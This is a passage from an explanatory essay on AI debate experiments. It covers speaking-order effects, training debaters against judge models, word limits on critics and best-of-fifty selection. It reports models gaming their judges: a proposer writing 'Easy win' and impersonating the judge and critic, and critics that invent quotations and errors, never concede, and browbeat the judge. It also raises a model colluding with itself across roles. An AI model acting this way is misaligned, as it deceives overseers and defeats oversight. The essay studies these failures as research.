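But the first speaker had also chosen the sides, after reading about a judge who disagreed with it. It therefore often argued against its own view, which the second speaker then had to defend. If Haiku also preferred that view, the second speaker would have had an advantage even if speaking order made no difference.

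The human judges in Liu and colleagues' study appeared to favour the first speaker instead. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so these figures compare one pair of stories with another. Among people who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right about the two stories in which the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% about the other two. The speaking order may have caused the gap, or the first two stories may have been easier to judge.

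Speaking order can also matter when AI models discuss a question without a judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), when the strongest of three models spoke first rather than last, it had more influence on the majority's answer and the group was more accurate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the first speaker's politics affected the attitudes of all the models early in a discussion, but the effect had disappeared by the closing remarks.

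Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by having both debaters write each round's speech before seeing the other's. Carro and colleagues ran some of their debates this way and showed the judge the speeches in both orders. Writing simultaneously keeps either debater from getting an extra reply, and showing both orders cancels out any preference for the first or last speech across many verdicts. A single verdict can still depend on the order in which the judge read the speeches. An overseer with an AI judge can run it twice, once in each order, and distrust any verdict that changes. With people, this takes two judges, who may disagree for reasons other than the order.

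## What happens when AI systems are trained to win

Training on a judge's verdicts gives debaters many thousands of chances to learn what sways that judge. It is also the closest thing to an experiment on a school of disputation, because researchers can compare a trained model with a copy saved before training, which they cannot do with medieval students.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early success in 2024. A small model, Llama 3 8B, debated copies of itself about stories that the judge could not read. The researchers assigned the sides and rewarded speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's answer. After training, the model beat its earlier version 82.5% of the time, and the judge was right 4 percentage points more often. When the researchers trained the model to argue alone, it became more persuasive, but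 the judge became no more accurate.

Training almost doubled the number of quoted words in the debaters' speeches. The trained consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated material from their first. Refutation probably had little to do with the judge's improvement, since verdicts were equally accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply.

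### Arguing with nobody to answer

In more recent experiments, models write their own answers to mathematics problems instead of defending assigned ones, so researchers can check whether training improves the answers.

A model trained without an opponent may learn only to persuade the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them when a judge model, which could not see the official solution, accepted their answers. With one judge, the smallest model's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the smallest judge that Wang paired with this model, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

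One solution that fooled a stronger judge concerns three people who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It gets all three numbers right and writes out the sum 5 + 8 + 28, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so greater size did not protect them. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply, and that ability seemed to matter more than their lead over the solver. But Wang had only 12 pairings of judge and solver, too few to separate the two explanations.

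When Kenton and colleagues trained a much larger model as a proposer on competition problems, without a critic, it began to impersonate the judge or the absent critic inside its own solutions. It did this in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by the 60% mark.

In one of these problems, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunchtime, a colleague hears that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive straight after lunch, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the older letters have been typed. The judge accepted the answer of 128 from a solution in which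 the proposer had also written "Easy win" and claimed that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find it easy to follow.

The judge also became less careful as training went on, and its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues suspect that such tricks spread easily because the judge often makes the same mistake on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique may help with only a few.

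### Adding a critic

In the debate version, the same model played both proposer and critic. The judge was a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the model for correct answers.

Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was:

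- 72.6% for the lone proposer
- 74.7% for the proposer with a critic
- 77.3% for the model rewarded for true answers

The last figure is roughly the best that training with a judge could hope to achieve. Kenton and colleagues therefore ask how much of the gap between the first and last figures debate closed:

- share of the gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

This figure is less certain than the gain of two percentage points, though it sounds more impressive, because the researchers did only one training run on true answers. If that run's real peak was 75.85%, the bottom of their 95% interval, debate recovered about 66% of the gap. They also put the probability that debate beat the lone proposer at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

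After the peak, the lone proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues could tell when to stop training because they had the correct answers, but a developer with only a judge's verdicts would see the reward rising and keep going.

The judge's verdicts also stayed informative for much longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Let *a* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *b* the wrong ones it rejects, *c* the wrong ones it accepts, and *d* the right ones it rejects. Then:

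- coefficient = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and whether the solutions are right is 0.52. If the proposer learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts 68 of the right solutions and 28 of the wrong ones, the correlation falls to 0.09. The judge's accuracy falls only from 80% to 70%, and the proposer's average reward goes up.

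Slower training with a critic could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep it stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A lone proposer's accuracy might also have taken longer to decline if it had been trained that slowly. However, accuracy with a critic levelled off after about 40% of the training and did not decline afterwards, whereas the lone proposer's did.

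The researchers also matched proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other. They found no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and one of them starts lying again. The critic stopped improving after roughly a quarter of the training, and the proposer stopped somewhat later.

### The critic stops conceding

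Most of the critics were told to be an "Honest Broker". They were to say so if the solution was right, and misleading the judge would be a failure of their role. They often confirmed solutions early in training but rarely did by the end. Critics told to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

The rewards probably explain this. A critic that confirms a right solution earns nothing if all eight of the judge's votes go to the proposer. If it instead objects that the problem doesn't specify whether the numbers are real or complex, and this changes one of the eight votes, it earns 0.125. There is no penalty for an objection that fails. The untrained critics that Elasky and colleagues used had no such reason to keep objecting.

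Locke complained that disputants in the schools kept arguing even when they knew they were wrong. It is less clear whether these critics knew they were wrong. The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained it to do so using the true answers. Human debaters come to believe some of what they argue, but nobody measured whether the critics did.

Some of the critic's objections were good. One problem was to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The proposer worked out a lower limit for one of the sums, assumed the sum could reach it, and got an answer of about 15.86. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that no positive numbers produce that value. The judge checked this and ruled for the critic. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the wrong answer was close enough to look plausible.

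In another debate, the proposer solved a logarithm problem correctly and checked a special case separately. The critic called the separate check a contradiction and said the solution was wrong. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the criticism.

Kenton and colleagues don't mind much if the critic lies, because they intend to keep only the proposer's first answer once the system is in use. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt. But a real lawyer may not offer evidence they know to be false. These critics also fell short of the comparison by using bold type and capitals, and by telling the judge that it must rule against a solution because of what they called its catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

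### Why the critics needed a word limit

These critics had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critics won by writing at length, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to anticipate the critic's objections.

The researchers tried limiting the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits worked. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debates, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

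Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless someone restricts the players. A word limit is a crude way to do this because it also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. In the example about the two sums, 100 words were enough because the flaw was in a single assumption, but another flaw might take a page to explain to a weaker reader.

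Rewarding the critic directly for honesty did not work either. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever that was, but it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or too erratically for the critic to learn from.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see how much the exchange itself helped. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone.

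The critic's conduct got much worse. It mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid points were usually that the proposer had copied something down wrongly. The judge was easily swayed, but its verdicts and the proposer's accuracy still held up better than they did without a critic.

Both held up better still when the proposer could reply. Training under the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge without one. A rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge in early tests, presumably because that judge could already catch most bluffs by checking the mathematics itself.

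In one debate under the weakened judge, the proposer correctly found two numbers *x* and *y*, where *y* is three-quarters of *x* and *x* to the power *y* equals *y* to the power *x*. The critic did not identify a mistake, but urged the judge to look very carefully at one of the derivatives. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained its purpose, and the judge accepted the solution. An invented quotation should be even easier to answer, since the proposer only has to say that it never wrote those words.

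In its reply, the proposer used capitals and bold type too, and accused the critic of misconduct. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had when only the critic wrote this way. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra rounds, but say they had hoped both sides would behave better.

### How bad arguments can train good answers

A proposer can get better at mathematics even when it faces false objections and unfair verdicts, as long as right answers earn more reward than wrong ones. In a common form of training, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the trainers reinforce the attempts that earn more than the average.

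In an invented example with 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones, a judge working without a critic has learned to accept nearly all of them. When a critic attacks every solution, the judge rejects half of the right ones.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | Advantage of being right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 73% | 10 points |
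| Critic that always attacks | 35 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 62% | 40 points |

The judge is wrong more often with the critic, and a correct solution has only an even chance of being accepted. But a correct solution now improves the proposer's chances by 40 percentage points instead of 10, so the proposer has a much stronger incentive to do the mathematics. The critic strengthens this incentive as long as false objections succeed less often against correct solutions than true objections do against wrong ones. If the critic wins every time, all solutions get the same reward and the proposer learns nothing, which may be what went wrong in the runs without a word limit.

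Kenton and colleagues ran a test that supports this explanation, in which they told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. At first it obeyed, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. After enough training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, presumably because that was the easier way to win. They also told a critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge believed them, so the verdicts got worse. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level as without these instructions.

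Even if the critic's speeches are discarded, the model may keep what it learned from producing them. The proposer and the critic are the same model with different instructions, so every reward for an invented quotation also changes the model that people will use. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because they fear that a model rewarded for cheating on one task may become more willing to cheat on others. The same fear should apply to a model rewarded for bluffing as a critic. They did not test whether the bluffing spread. Using separate models for the two roles would take twice as much memory.

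They also note that the method assumes both sides are trying to win. A model that already wanted to deceive its overseers could cooperate with itself across the two roles to fool the judge.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with less encouraging results. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, and with a weak judge it rose more than a lone proposer's did. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

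Kenton and colleagues think the main difference is task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers held it back by limiting how long it could reason. Easy problems may also encourage bluffing. If nine solutions in ten are right, an honest critic can win at most one debate in ten. To win more, a critic must persuade the judge that correct solutions are wrong. On Kenton and colleagues' harder problems, about three solutions in ten were wrong early on, so the critic had more real mistakes to find.

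The models and rules differed too. Wells and colleagues used a smaller model and an even smaller judge, whereas Kenton and colleagues' normal judge was good enough to work through much of the mathematics. In the version with two critical speeches, the critic spoke last, after the proposer's reply, while in Kenton and colleagues' rebuttal the proposer spoke last. It is therefore unclear which difference kept the judge's verdicts stable.

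### Choosing the best of fifty

Training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to estimate its effects. In 2026 its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 criticisms of each solution, and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers then favoured the solutions, criticisms and replies that the judge rated best, which imitates the effect of training without changing the model.

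To do this they drew *n* solutions at random from the *N* available, putting each one back before the next draw, and kept the one with the highest score. If *k* is a solution's rank, with the best ranked *N*, then:

- chance of keeping that solution = (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, a single draw has a 2% chance of being the judge's favourite. Drawing ten times and keeping the one the judge likes most raises that chance to about 18%.

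Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions to programming problems less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this and also helped on formal proofs. A further reply helped on programming and grid puzzles but made the results worse on proofs. Giving the proposer more time to think did not match these gains on programming and puzzles, but it did better than debate on proofs.

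Picking the strongest criticism instead of a random one made almost no difference. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many criticisms helped a good deal, while picking the harshest of them mostly did not. This casts some doubt on whether the contest matters, since several ordinary reviewers might do as well as one determined to win.

In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, training a proposer against a critic that never changed gave results no better than training with no critic, and sometimes worse. The two findings may be compatible. A proposer in training has thousands of chances to discover what an unchanging critic overlooks, and can then use it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment's method treats each problem separately and can only select from speeches the model already writes, so it could not have produced a habit like impersonating the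 judge. It also couldn't show critics becoming less willing to concede, because they were told from the start not to.

In one case, the judge was right to reject a formula but was persuaded by a wrong calculation. The problem was about a walker who moves at random around a star-shaped network until every point has been visited. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps from a single example. For a centre with two points attached, the formula gives 6. A weak criticism gave the same average and included a concession that the formula matched this case. The winning criticism gave an average of 4 as the reason the formula was broken. The correct average is 5: one step to the first point, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other.

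### Answers that someone can check

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and used them to find the peak, to see that accuracy collapsed without a word limit, and to confirm that it didn't collapse with one. A developer without the answers would notice if a critic won every debate, but might not notice if it won slightly more often than it should.

Mathematics also makes judging easier because the judge can redo a calculation and ignore the debaters' rhetoric. A judge has less to redo when deciding whether a research plan is promising or a summary is fair. Objections to ambiguous wording rarely won a majority of votes in these debates, but they might often win in debates about research plans, since almost any plan is ambiguous somewhere. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive or flattering arguments much harder to resist on questions like these.

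In one respect, though, their setup made judging harder. Only the final answer counted, so a judge who confirmed a flaw in the reasoning still had to work out whether the answer was wrong. In the theory of AI debate, the judge should be able to decide by checking one small step. Matching the rewards to the theory's assumptions may not be enough either. Guan and Hou took care to do this in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained language models to play prover–estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers, but they still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

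Kenton and colleagues hope to move on to questions without checkable answers. They suggest using the judgments of a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, in place of known answers. This could reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but it would miss any that work on both, and AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.
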